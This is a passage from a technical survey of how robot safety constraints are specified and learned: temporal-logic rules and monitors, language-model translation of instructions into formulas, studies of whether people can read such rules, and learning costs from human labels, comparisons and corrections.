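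The effects on safety were mixed. On the hardest driving setting, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. On the easiest, it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and it did not change detectably in the other driving setting or the goal task. Any benefit must have come mainly from the reward bonus. Part of the improvement on the hardest setting may also have come from the agent driving less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no collision cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

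The paper's subtitle, "Safety Gains without Anticipation", refers to a separate test on the racing task. Tetteh and Fleming compared CLIP scores for frames 1 to 40 steps before a collision with scores for other collision-free frames. A useful warning score would be higher before a collision in well over half of these comparisons. The scores they tested were higher in only 15% to 50% of them, so they tended to be lower before a collision. One signal derived from the scores recognised collisions in progress fairly well. They did not run this test on the driving tasks, and no policy completed any of the racing route's seven stages.

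### What people can check before training

The three approaches leave different things for a person to inspect and supply:

| Objective | Open to inspection | Open to exploitation | Supplied by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Terms, thresholds and weights | A success condition or weight that doesn't match the person's wish | An instruction, and a fitness function or a choice between videos |
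| Constraints or costs | Contact points, target poses and cost code | Trade-offs in the final reward, and gaps in the cost code | In CoDex, an instruction and general reward terms; in Xue and colleagues' method, a rule, unsafe samples and a strictness range |
| Image scores | Instructions, and scores on test clips | Views that the model mistakes for success or progress | A description or demonstration of the task, sometimes with success labels |

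Generated code is the easiest to check before training. An engineer can read that a penalty starts at a speed of 0.02 and measure whether that threshold is too low. The instructions that Demo2Reward finds are also readable but harder to judge. One described a blue stick as red, and Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording can fit the VLM's perception better than an accurate description, so correcting the colour could make the rewards less reliable. If a model scores images, an engineer can test it on recorded failures, but the most important failures may appear only after a policy has learned to produce them.

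## Rules about order and timing in temporal logic

A condition on single states cannot express requirements about the order of events. Suppose the arm has to carry a full cup of coffee to a sink, empty it and put it on a drying rack, and the instruction is "do not tilt the cup until it is over the sink". Tilting the cup above the table on the way to the sink spills the coffee, but the same tilt in the same place is harmless on the way to the rack because the cup is empty. A constraint function returns the same number for both moments, so it has to forbid both tilts or allow both.

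ReKep sets the order of a task by dividing it into stages, each with its own path constraints. Temporal logic puts the order into the rule itself. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) uses temporal logic because a goal of reaching the sofa doesn't specify which regions the robot must avoid on the way.

### Four operators and three rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a rollout as a list of time steps and records which *atomic propositions* are true at each one. For the cup, these could be "tilted" (by more than 30 degrees), "sink" (the cup is over the sink), "near" (within 10 centimetres of the laptop) and "rack" (the cup is on the rack). Logicians traditionally define LTL for sequences that never end, but Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, also describe a version for finite ones, which suits rollouts. If the last step is *n*, the four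 main operators work as follows:

| Operator | Holds at step *i* if |
|---|---|
| Always, **G** φ | φ holds at every step from *i* to *n* |
| Eventually, **F** φ | φ holds at some step from *i* to *n* |
| Until, φ **U** ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* from *i* to *n*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| Weak until, φ **W** ψ | φ **U** ψ holds, or φ holds at every step from *i* to *n* |

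Neider and Roy's finite version of "until" leaves out step *i* itself, unlike their infinite version. The omission is probably a misprint, but taken literally, it would let the arm start with the cup tilted.

With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", three rules for the cup are:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{near}\qquad\qquad \mathbf{F}\,(\text{sink}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\text{rack})\qquad\qquad \neg\text{tilted}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{sink}$$

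The left-hand rule constrains the path throughout the rollout. The middle rule requires the cup to be over the sink at some point and on the rack later. The right-hand rule expresses the instruction about tilting. An arm that never moves satisfies it, because weak until doesn't require the cup to reach the sink. With ordinary until, that arm would break the rule.

The English word "until" can mean either weak until or ordinary until, and specialists differ on which to use. A 1999 collection of rule patterns uses weak until for this kind of instruction, while *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary until.

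Another gap in the tilting rule is that it stops applying once the cup has been over the sink, even if the cup still contains coffee. An arm could swing the full cup across the sink, pour the coffee on the floor and set the cup on the rack, and still satisfy all three rules, provided it stays away from the laptop. An engineer could instead require the cup to be over the sink whenever it is tilted and contains coffee. That is again a condition on single states, but the robot would have to detect whether the cup contains coffee.

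### Deadlines and margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities on measured quantities and allows time limits on the operators. It also gives each rule a *margin*, usually called its robustness, which is positive when the rollout satisfies the rule and negative when the rollout violates it. For a single inequality, the margin is the constraint function with its sign reversed. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

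Suppose the cup must tilt by at most 30 degrees until it is within 10 centimetres of the sink's centre, which it has to reach within 5 seconds. One measurement per second gives this trace:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt θ (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 22 | 18 | 35 | 60 |
| Distance *d* (cm) | 80 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 − θ | 25 | 18 | 8 | 12 | −5 | −30 |
| 10 − *d* | −70 | −50 | −25 | −5 | 4 | 6 |

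The margin of the until rule is

$$\rho=\max_{0\le j\le 5}\ \min\Bigl(10-d_j,\ \min_{k<j}\,(30-\theta_k)\Bigr)$$

The formula gives a result for each second *j* as a possible moment of arrival. Before 4 seconds, the cup was still too far from the sink, so the results are negative. For *j* = 4, the distance margin is 4 and the smallest earlier tilt margin is 8, so the result is 4. For *j* = 5, the result is −5, because the cup was already tilted too far at 4 seconds. The largest result is 4, so the trace satisfies the rule. With a deadline of 3 seconds, the margin would be −5.

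The formula compares centimetres with degrees, so the margin depends on the units, much as the compromise between conflicting limits did in training. Dividing each quantity by its limit changes the tilt margin to 8/30 ≈ 0.27 and the distance margin to 4/10 = 0.4, so the overall margin is now 0.27. A planner that maximises the margin would bring the cup closer to the sink's centre under the original formula, but hold it more upright at 2 seconds under the rescaled one.

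### An automaton as a monitor

To check the tilting rule during a rollout, a program has to remember only whether the cup has already been over the sink. A *finite automaton* provides that memory. It has a fixed number of modes and switches between them according to the propositions that are true at each step. The automaton for ¬tilted **W** sink has three modes:

| Current mode | Cup over the sink | Elsewhere, upright | Elsewhere, tilted |
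|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Released | Waiting | Violated |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

It starts in "waiting". A safe and an unsafe rollout take it through these steps:

| Step | Safe rollout | Mode | Unsafe rollout | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright over the table | Waiting | Upright over the table | Waiting |
| 2 | Upright over the table | Waiting | Tilted over the table | Violated |
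| 3 | Tilted over the sink | Released | Upright over the sink | Violated |
| 4 | Tilted over the table | Released | Tilted over the sink | Violated |

The safe rollout ends with the cup tilted over the table, exactly as in step 2 of the unsafe rollout, but by then the automaton is in a different mode. A rollout that ends in "waiting" satisfies the weak until but violates the ordinary until.

A program that runs such an automaton alongside the robot is called a *monitor*, and the ManiGuard benchmark applies monitors to robot rollouts. The mode can also be added to the state. A constraint function that returns 1 in "violated" and 0 otherwise then turns the ordering rule into a path constraint that a planner or learning algorithm can use. Zhou and colleagues used the same technique when they gave their policy the highest cost so far as an input. The monitor still depends on correct propositions.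 If the vision system misidentifies the draining board as the sink, the monitor switches to "released" too early.

### From text to constraints with CaStL

Most people who use robots can't write temporal logic. *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) uses GPT-4o to turn ordinary text into constraints for a planner, which chooses a sequence of actions and then looks for a motion for each. CaStL doesn't use temporal logic, but its constraints can express some of the same rules about order and timing. A goal constraint must hold at the end of the plan. A blocking constraint, such as never moving the orange blocks, must hold throughout. An ordering constraint forbids an action until some condition is true.

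In one example, a robot must visit every room with a bed, starting with the one with the largest bed. GPT-4o first replaces the descriptions with names, so the robot must visit rooms 2, 5 and 6, starting with room 5. It then checks whether the text contains any ordering or blocking constraints and, if so, sorts the requirements by type. It writes the goals in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. It rephrases each remaining constraint in a fixed pattern, "never" for blocking and "do not … until …" for ordering (the paper assigns these patterns the other way round, apparently by mistake). Finally, it writes a Python script that adds the constraints to the planner. If the script has a syntax error, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again. It also checks whether the script matches the original text.

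Guo and colleagues ran 11 trials of each type of task in six simulated environments, two each for a house with locked rooms, a kitchen and a table with blocks. They compared CaStL with a version that wrote the PDDL and the script directly and with a method that splits the task into subtasks. Averaged over the six environments, the success rates of the action plans were:

| Constraints besides the goal | CaStL | Direct translation | Subtasks |
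|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 71% | 48% |
| Ordering | 94% | 83% | 45% |
| Blocking | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| Ordering and blocking | 77% | 62% | 20% |
| Ordering, blocking and object attributes | 74% | 41% | 23% |

Direct translation did poorly even when the task had no extra constraints, because it often added constraints that weren't in the text. Splitting the task works for some ordering rules, but a rule such as "never touch the orange blocks" applies to every subtask.

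A correct action plan doesn't guarantee that the arm can carry it out. In the simpler blocks environment without extra constraints, all of CaStL's action plans were correct, but the planner found motions for only 64% of them.

The results also depend on worked examples in the prompt, which an expert has to write for each domain. When Guo and colleagues used examples from the blocks domain for tasks in the simpler kitchen domain, success fell from 91% to 18% with blocking constraints and from 100% to 73% with ordering constraints. GPT-4o's errors included leaving out part of an action, referring to objects that didn't exist, and confusing a condition with its negation.

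### Errors of syntax, meaning and grounding

A *syntax error* makes the translation an invalid formula, such as one with a missing bracket. An *error of meaning* produces a valid formula for a different rule, such as "eventually tilted" instead of "never tilted". A *grounding error* ties a symbol to the wrong thing, such as "sink" to the dishwasher.

The translator by Schön and colleagues always produces a syntactically valid formula, though the formula can still misstate the intended rule. It uses a small language model to answer fixed questions, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and a conventional program to assemble the formula from the answers. For nested rules that no list of questions covers, the model picks one symbol at a time from those the syntax allows.

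Researchers measure errors of meaning by comparing the output with a reference formula. Two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ are equivalent if no sequence of steps satisfies one and violates the other. Software can check equivalence by building automata for φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ and ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂ and confirming that neither accepts any sequence.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, used this test on a system trained with over 200,000 requirements from thirteen technical fields. Of its outputs, 86% passed an automatic check that rejects formulas that are impossible to satisfy or impossible to break, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. The final training stage rewards formulas for passing this check and needing few repairs. "Always *p*" would earn the full reward for any instruction, so the reward does not favor the right rule over another valid one. Even so, removing this stage lowered the share of equivalent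 formulas by over 30% in relative terms.

Schön and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. Their tests cover instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects, sentences whose formulas have structures absent from the training data, and commands for a mine rover. The percentages of outputs equivalent to the reference were:

| Translator | Places and objects | New structures | Mine rover |
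|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |

Even Opus 5.5 and Astra mistranslated about a quarter of the sentences with new structures, although Schön and colleagues ran each model only once. Some of the counted errors may be defensible readings, since a formula with weak until counts as wrong if the reference uses ordinary until. The mine rover figures may be optimistic, because a language model paraphrased the commands and people may phrase theirs less predictably. The team's own translator runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and takes about a second per instruction about places or the mine.

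These figures barely measure grounding, because the translators receive a list of candidate names, such as "street_5" and "parking_lot_2", and never have to find street 5 with a camera. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduces a benchmark that also requires systems to tie symbols to conditions in a concrete world, and reports a severe drop in accuracy when they do. Moving to a new robot domain is also difficult. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), an existing translator, Lang2LTL, seemed unable to exceed 88% on general tasks in such a domain without retraining.

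Translation into STL also requires numbers. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most research on translation uses true-or-false propositions and so avoids thresholds, physical units and time conversions. Researchers still rely on people to check the result. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the STL formulas, and annotators who know formal methods verify their syntax and meaning. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also calls for accurate human supervision, and it says that efficiently checking whether a set of STL requirements is consistent is an open problem.

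### Whether people can check a rule by reading it

Human supervision helps only if people can recognise a wrong rule. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found little evidence that people can do this with temporal logic, though researchers often present it as an advantage of formal rules over neural networks. The paper reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

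They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases, each pairing a map for a game of capture the flag with an STL rule for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rule. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and avoid the red players, who never moved. Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees, and earned money for correct answers.

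On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A person who reads ¬tilted **W** sink could make the same mistake by picturing the arm emptying the cup over the sink and overlooking that it could carry the cup past the sink and pour on the floor.

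Participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not they were right. The English text was the most popular format, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy. The game was new to everyone, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that engineers would do equally badly with a system they know.

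### Examples, paraphrases and alternatives

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game with 55 participants to test whether people understand a rule better when they have to work out what it permits. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a rule before calling it valid, or a losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a monitor rejected paths that broke the rule. A control group only read the rules.

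The group with the monitor judged 67% of the rules correctly, the group without it 66% and the control group 62%. These differences weren't statistically significant, but with only 13 to 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest benefit. A guess had a 50% chance of being right, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 45% in the earlier study, which had three possible answers. The groups that drew paths took about twice as long as the control group. Without the monitor, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rule.

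Participants who wrongly approved a rule had often drawn paths that did satisfy it, so finding good examples didn't keep them from missing the bad ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having software look for edge cases instead, for example by showing varied rollouts that satisfy an STL rule by a very small margin. For the tilting rule, this search might find a cup tilted by 29 degrees but miss the arm that pours on the floor, which could satisfy the rule by a wide margin.

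Translating a rule back into plain language has little direct support either. Siu and colleagues' English text was a literal rendering of the formula, and a freer explanation might work better. Quansah and Bonnah report that human evaluators found their system's freer explanations fluent, accurate and appropriate to the context, but a reader can find an explanation clear and still approve the wrong rule. Schön and colleagues used back-translation to filter training data, without a human reader. They kept a paraphrase written by Claude Opus 5.5 only if the same model could translate it back into an equivalent formula, and 7,488 of 7,780 passed. This catches inconsistencies, but a paraphrase would still pass if the model misread a phrase the same way in both directions.

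Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several rules and asking which one is right, since this removes the temptation to approve whatever is on the screen. The equivalence test could supply examples for this choice. If a translator can't determine which of the two meanings of "until" is intended, software can produce a rollout that satisfies one formula and violates the other, in this case one where the arm never reaches the sink. The user then only has to say whether that rollout is acceptable.

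A user could also label rollouts as good or bad instead of writing a formula. Neider and Roy survey algorithms that search for the smallest LTL formula that every good example satisfies and every bad example violates. If all the examples are good, the smallest such formula is "true", which permits everything. Some algorithms therefore look for the strictest formula of a limited size that fits the good examples.

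## Learning constraints from people's judgements and corrections

When a user labels rollouts as good or bad, the robot can learn a cost function, usually a neural network, instead of a logical formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then limit the total cost. Unlike inference from expert demonstrations, this doesn't require anyone who can do the task well. For example, a person who can't steer a robot arm may still see that it is about to spill the coffee. People can also say which of two rollouts is better, or push the robot in a better direction while it moves.

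### Labelling behaviour as safe or unsafe

If a person reports that a robot arm did something unsafe during a ten-second trip, the algorithm still has to work out which moments to avoid. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses this problem for tasks in which the engineer knows the reward and the limit on total cost, but not the cost function. It assumes that each state-action pair costs 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. An evaluator watches a whole rollout, which the software then cuts into segments of equal length. The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.

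If *p*(*s*) is the estimated probability that state *s* is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of *p*(*s*) over its states. This product shrinks quickly. With 500 states that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is 0.7%, and training on such products is unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every state the label of its segment and train a classifier on single states. With ideal training, its estimate is

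$$p(s)=\frac{d_{\text{safe}}(s)}{d_{\text{safe}}(s)+d_{\text{unsafe}}(s)}$$

where the *d* are the frequencies with which the state appears in segments labelled safe and unsafe. A state gets a cost of 1 if *p*(*s*) is below one half.

An unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless state can also get a cost of 1. Suppose a person labels whole trips, and every trip starts with the cup upright over its coaster. If the untrained arm spills coffee in 700 of its first 1,000 trips, the starting state has *p* = 0.3, so the classifier marks it as unsafe. The arm would have to complete more than 400 further trips without a spill before the classifier marked that state as safe.

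The learned cost errs only on the side of caution, so a policy that keeps it within the limit also keeps the true cost within the limit. This guarantee assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that every state has appeared in the labelled data. Shorter segments make the learned cost less overcautious, but only labels on single states eliminate the overcaution.

To reduce the evaluator's work, the software groups similar states and counts how often each group has appeared in labelled rollouts. It shows the evaluator a new rollout only if it contains a minimum number of states from groups that have not yet appeared. (The algorithm printed in the paper reverses this test, but the text is clear.) Requests for labels become rarer as the policy settles into familiar behaviour. With about 2,000 rollouts to label, this method worked better than choosing rollouts at random or choosing those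 the classifier was least certain about.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the task. In these tests, the evaluator was a script that read the true cost from the simulator. For seven simulated tasks with limits on position or speed, one label per rollout was enough, and the script labelled between about 650 and 4,200 rollouts. Four tasks with small obstacles and three driving tasks needed a label for every time step. In one of the obstacle tasks, the script labelled about 7,900 rollouts of 1,000 steps each, which makes 7.9 million labels. A person giving one label per second would need three months without a break, although marking whole stretches at once would be faster. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that labelling single states takes a lot of effort and that real people's labels would be noisier.

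In seven of the 11 tasks other than driving, the policies earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues also reused a learned cost to train a four-legged robot without new labels. They had trained the cost with a simple point-shaped robot, leaving that robot's speed and acceleration out of the classifier's inputs. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37, and its reward was 1.20, compared with 1.45 for training with the true cost.

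### Comparing two rollouts

A person may find it easier to say which of two trips was safer than to decide whether either was safe enough. The usual way to learn from such answers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each rollout τ a score and assumes that the probability of preferring one rollout depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the score is a cost *C*, so that lower is better, the model is

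$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\sigma\bigl(C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where τ₁ ≻ τ₂ means that the person prefers τ₁. If two trips with the cup have costs of 1 and 3, the difference is 2 and the person prefers the cheaper trip with a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the cost function so that the recorded answers become as probable as possible.

If the costs were 101 and 103, the probability would still be 0.88. Adding the same number to every rollout's cost never changes a prediction, so comparisons can't show where safe behaviour ends. Suppose three trips spill 0, 5 and 50 millilitres of coffee, and one person tolerates up to 1 millilitre while another tolerates up to 20. Both prefer the smaller spill in every pair, but they disagree about whether the second trip was acceptable. This matters more for learning a constraint, which needs the threshold, than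 for learning a reward, because adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines comparisons with safety labels, as some earlier research did. It treats a label as a comparison with an imaginary rollout that lies exactly at the limit and has a cost of 0, so the probability that a rollout with cost *C* is safe is σ(−*C*). The comparisons order the rollouts and the labels determine where zero lies, so the learned cost works as a constraint function for whole rollouts.

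### Why a correct ranking can still be unsafe

Li and colleagues identify two drawbacks of the standard model that remain even with labels. One is that it can misjudge the average cost even when it gets the order right. This matters because the limit applies to the expected cost, which depends on how bad the accidents are. Accident costs often have a long tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more. Li and colleagues find that the standard model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, which understates the average.

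Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, nine trips have a cost of 10 each and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy breaks the limit. A learned cost of −0.5 for each of the nine trips and 4 for the tenth correctly ranks the tenth trip as the worst and gives it a positive cost. But the learned average is −0.05, which is below zero, so the training algorithm treats the policy as safe.

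The other drawback is that a cost function can predict people's answers well but give most rollouts nearly the same value, so the policy gets little guidance during training about what to avoid.

To correct the average, Li and colleagues add a *dead zone* above the threshold. For an unsafe rollout, ordinary training minimises −ln σ(*C*), which pushes the cost above 0. Li and colleagues instead minimise −ln σ(*C* − δ). With δ = 1, training pushes a cost of 5 upward as strongly as it previously pushed a cost of 4. If the tenth trip's cost rises from 4 to 5, the learned average becomes 0.05 and the algorithm detects the violation.

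The labels don't record how bad an unsafe rollout was, so δ stands in for a severity judgement that people weren't asked to give. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone makes the tail heavier, but not that the tail matches the true one. In two navigation tasks, δ = 1 was the best of four values, and δ = 2 made the policies too cautious. While the policy trains, the software adjusts δ so that the share of rollouts the model classifies as unsafe matches the share in new labels. This wouldn't help in the example with ten trips, because both shares are 10% from the start.

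To address the lack of guidance, they add a training term that rewards variation in the learned costs. In one navigation task, this term raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4 at about the same true cost. When the term was weighted ten times more heavily, the reward fell to 6.5.

The main results come from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. In the three navigation tasks, the average true costs, with rewards in brackets, were:

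| Task | Cost limit | True cost known | Li and colleagues' method | Standard model | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

In the button task, the standard model predicted labels slightly more accurately than the new method (82% against 80%), but its policy exceeded the cost limit by over a quarter. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor test of whether a learned cost will keep a robot safe.

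Chirra and colleagues' method was far too cautious in this comparison, probably because it received labels only for whole rollouts. In their own study, they had used a label for every step in the goal and pushing tasks.

Li and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per task, which would take a person about 56 hours at ten seconds each. A script answered the queries without error using the true cost, and they acknowledge that their method assumes error-free answers. 18,000 of the queries were about rollouts from an agent trained with the true cost, so a real application would need another source of informative rollouts.

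### Judgements that mix safety with other wishes

Li and colleagues' queries are only about safety. But a person who says which trip they prefer may also be thinking of its speed or destination. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study comparisons from many users who have different, unknown goals but share a safety rule. They model each user's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which is −*K* for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

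Suppose a rollout has *L* steps and the personal reward per step is between −*M* and *M*. The personal rewards of two rollouts can then differ by at most 2*LM*. If *K* is larger than that, every user prefers every safe rollout to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons will then rank all safe rollouts above all unsafe ones. Assuming such a large *K* also removes the threshold problem, because any visit to an unsafe state is unacceptable. However, it rules out users who would accept a small spill for a faster delivery.

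The learned reward also contains the users' personal goals, which can conflict with a new task when it is added to that task's reward. If most of the users wanted the cup at the left end of the table, the learned reward will pull the arm to the left even when the new task is to deliver the cup to the right. Reducing its weight weakens both this pull and the protection against spills. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all rollouts as that group does. The share their proof requires can be as high as 99% for 100 rollouts, but in their experiments a ratio of ten to one was enough to harm performance on new tasks.

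Their remedy is to combine behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network summarises each user's comparisons as a short code that represents the user's goal, and a policy learns how to act for each code. For a new task, a second policy chooses a code at each step to maximise only the new task's reward. It can select only behaviours that fit some user's preferences, so those behaviours should all be safe if the users' preferences are. This safety guarantee requires the underlying policies to be optimal, and the bound on violations grows the further they are from optimal.

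Lin and Brown tested two versions on six simulated tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 is the result of an algorithm that knew the safety rule, and a cost of 1 is the result of one that ignored it:

| Training signal | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combined behaviours, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Learned reward and task reward with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

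The best results came from comparisons that concerned only safety. Asking people about safety separately, where possible, seems better than disentangling their motives afterwards. Combining behaviours is more useful when the comparisons already exist and people cannot be asked again. With this method, average reward and cost worsened by less than 0.02 when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, compared with at least 0.1 for the weighted sum.

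When Lin and Brown flipped some of the answers at random, safety got worse but the task reward barely changed, so an engineer who monitored only task success could miss the decline in safety. The answers in these experiments were simulated, and some of the recorded behaviour came from agents trained with the true safety rule.

### Ranking demonstrations by how bad they are

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) is a borderline case because its method still needs demonstrations, although these can be bad. A person sorts them into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says how far apart the groups are. Given the reward for the task, the algorithm infers which features of a state carry a penalty and how large the penalties are.

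The method subtracts a margin *m* from the preferred demonstration's score. If *R* is the average reward per step and the scale factor is left out, the probability of preferring demonstration *i* to demonstration *j* becomes σ(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ* − *m*). A larger margin forces the scores further apart. The margin comes from a person's judgement, unlike the equivalent gap in the dead zone, which the designer chooses. This lets the method distinguish between constraints of different severity. For a car, hitting a pedestrian is much worse than hitting a tree branch, but an ordinary comparison records only that it is worse.

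The algorithm proposes random changes to the penalties and usually keeps those that explain the ranking better. It doesn't have to train a new policy for each proposal, so it needs much less computation than the loop used in inverse constraint learning. Because it only learns penalties, it still doesn't determine how much violation is acceptable.

### Pushing the robot in a better direction

Labels and comparisons come after the behaviour. A person standing next to a robot can also correct it while it moves. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use such corrections to learn a constraint for a planner. The planner uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which means that it plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. It knows the cost *J* of the task, but not the weights θ in the constraint

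$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0$$

where ξ is the plan and each φ is a feature that an engineer has chosen, such as a distance or a speed. To keep the plan inside the constraint, the planner minimises

$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\bigl(-g_\theta(\xi)\bigr)$$

The logarithmic term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, and γ sets how strongly it counts.

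The software uses only the direction of a correction, so a nudge and a shove have the same effect. It infers from each correction that the push should lower *B* under the constraint the person has in mind. It also infers that the plan should still satisfy that constraint, because people usually intervene before something goes wrong.

Suppose the only unknown is θ, the clearance the arm must keep from a laptop. The constraint is θ − distance ≤ 0, and θ could be anything from 0 to 40 centimetres. The arm starts with a guess of 20. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the closest point of its current plan is 32 centimetres from it. The plan was already the best compromise between the task and a clearance of 20, so the person must want a larger clearance. Because the plan still satisfies the person's constraint, that clearance must also be below 32. The range narrows to between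 20 and 32, and the arm next tries 26.

With several weights, the range becomes a region with flat sides in *r* dimensions. Each correction cuts the region in two places, and one cut always passes through the current guess. The software therefore guesses near the middle, at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, so that any correction removes a substantial part. Xie and colleagues show that the volume shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − 1/*r* each time, which limits the number of corrections to

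$$K=\left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(\tau_r\rho^r/V_0\bigr)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

Here *V*₀ is the volume of the initial region, τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *r* dimensions, and ρ is the radius of a ball that fits inside the set of weights the person would accept. If each weight can vary over a range of 10 and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives 19 corrections for three weights and 276 for ten.

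The guarantee holds only if the initial region contains the weights the person would accept and the person's corrections meet both assumptions. If the region doesn't contain those weights, the algorithm is meant to detect and report this. The engineer has to choose ρ without knowing how much variation the person would accept.

Xie and colleagues assume that pushes point in a helpful direction on average, but their algorithm treats each push as if it were the average and never restores the possibilities it has ruled out. Late corrections cause a similar problem. Suppose the person wants a clearance of 30 centimetres but reacts only when the plan comes within 25. The algorithm then permanently rules out clearances of 25 centimetres or more, including the right one, and further pushes can only narrow the range that remains.

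Xie and colleagues ran user studies with two simulated games and a real robot arm that poured water while moving. They report that the robots learned the safety constraints from tens of corrections. Their studies give much stronger evidence about human effort than studies with scripted answers, although a constraint with a few chosen features is much easier to learn than a neural network.

### Effort, unfamiliar states and constraints outside the class

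The methods can be compared by what they ask of people and how they deal with states that nobody has judged:

| Method | People provide | Source of the answers in tests | Unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | Safe or unsafe labels | A script, for about 650 to 7,900 rollouts | The evaluator sees rollouts that contain them |
| Li and colleagues | Comparisons and labels | A script, for 20,000 queries | Some queries concern the current policy's rollouts |
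| Lin and Brown | Comparisons with mixed motives | Simulated users | The new policy stays close to behaviour that users preferred |
| Xie and colleagues | Pushes during operation | People, with tens of corrections | The same formula applies everywhere |

A neural network may give almost any cost to a state unlike those in its training data. If the cost is too low, the policy visits the state and the evaluator can correct the error, but only after the robot has done something unsafe. If the cost is too high, the policy avoids the state, so the evaluator never gets to correct the error. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this avoidance helps explain why their policies became overcautious when the software discarded older labels. Li and colleagues show the opposite error in their goal task, where removing the 2,000 queries about the current policy's behaviour raised the robot's average cost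 from 18.5 to 22.7, above the limit of 20.

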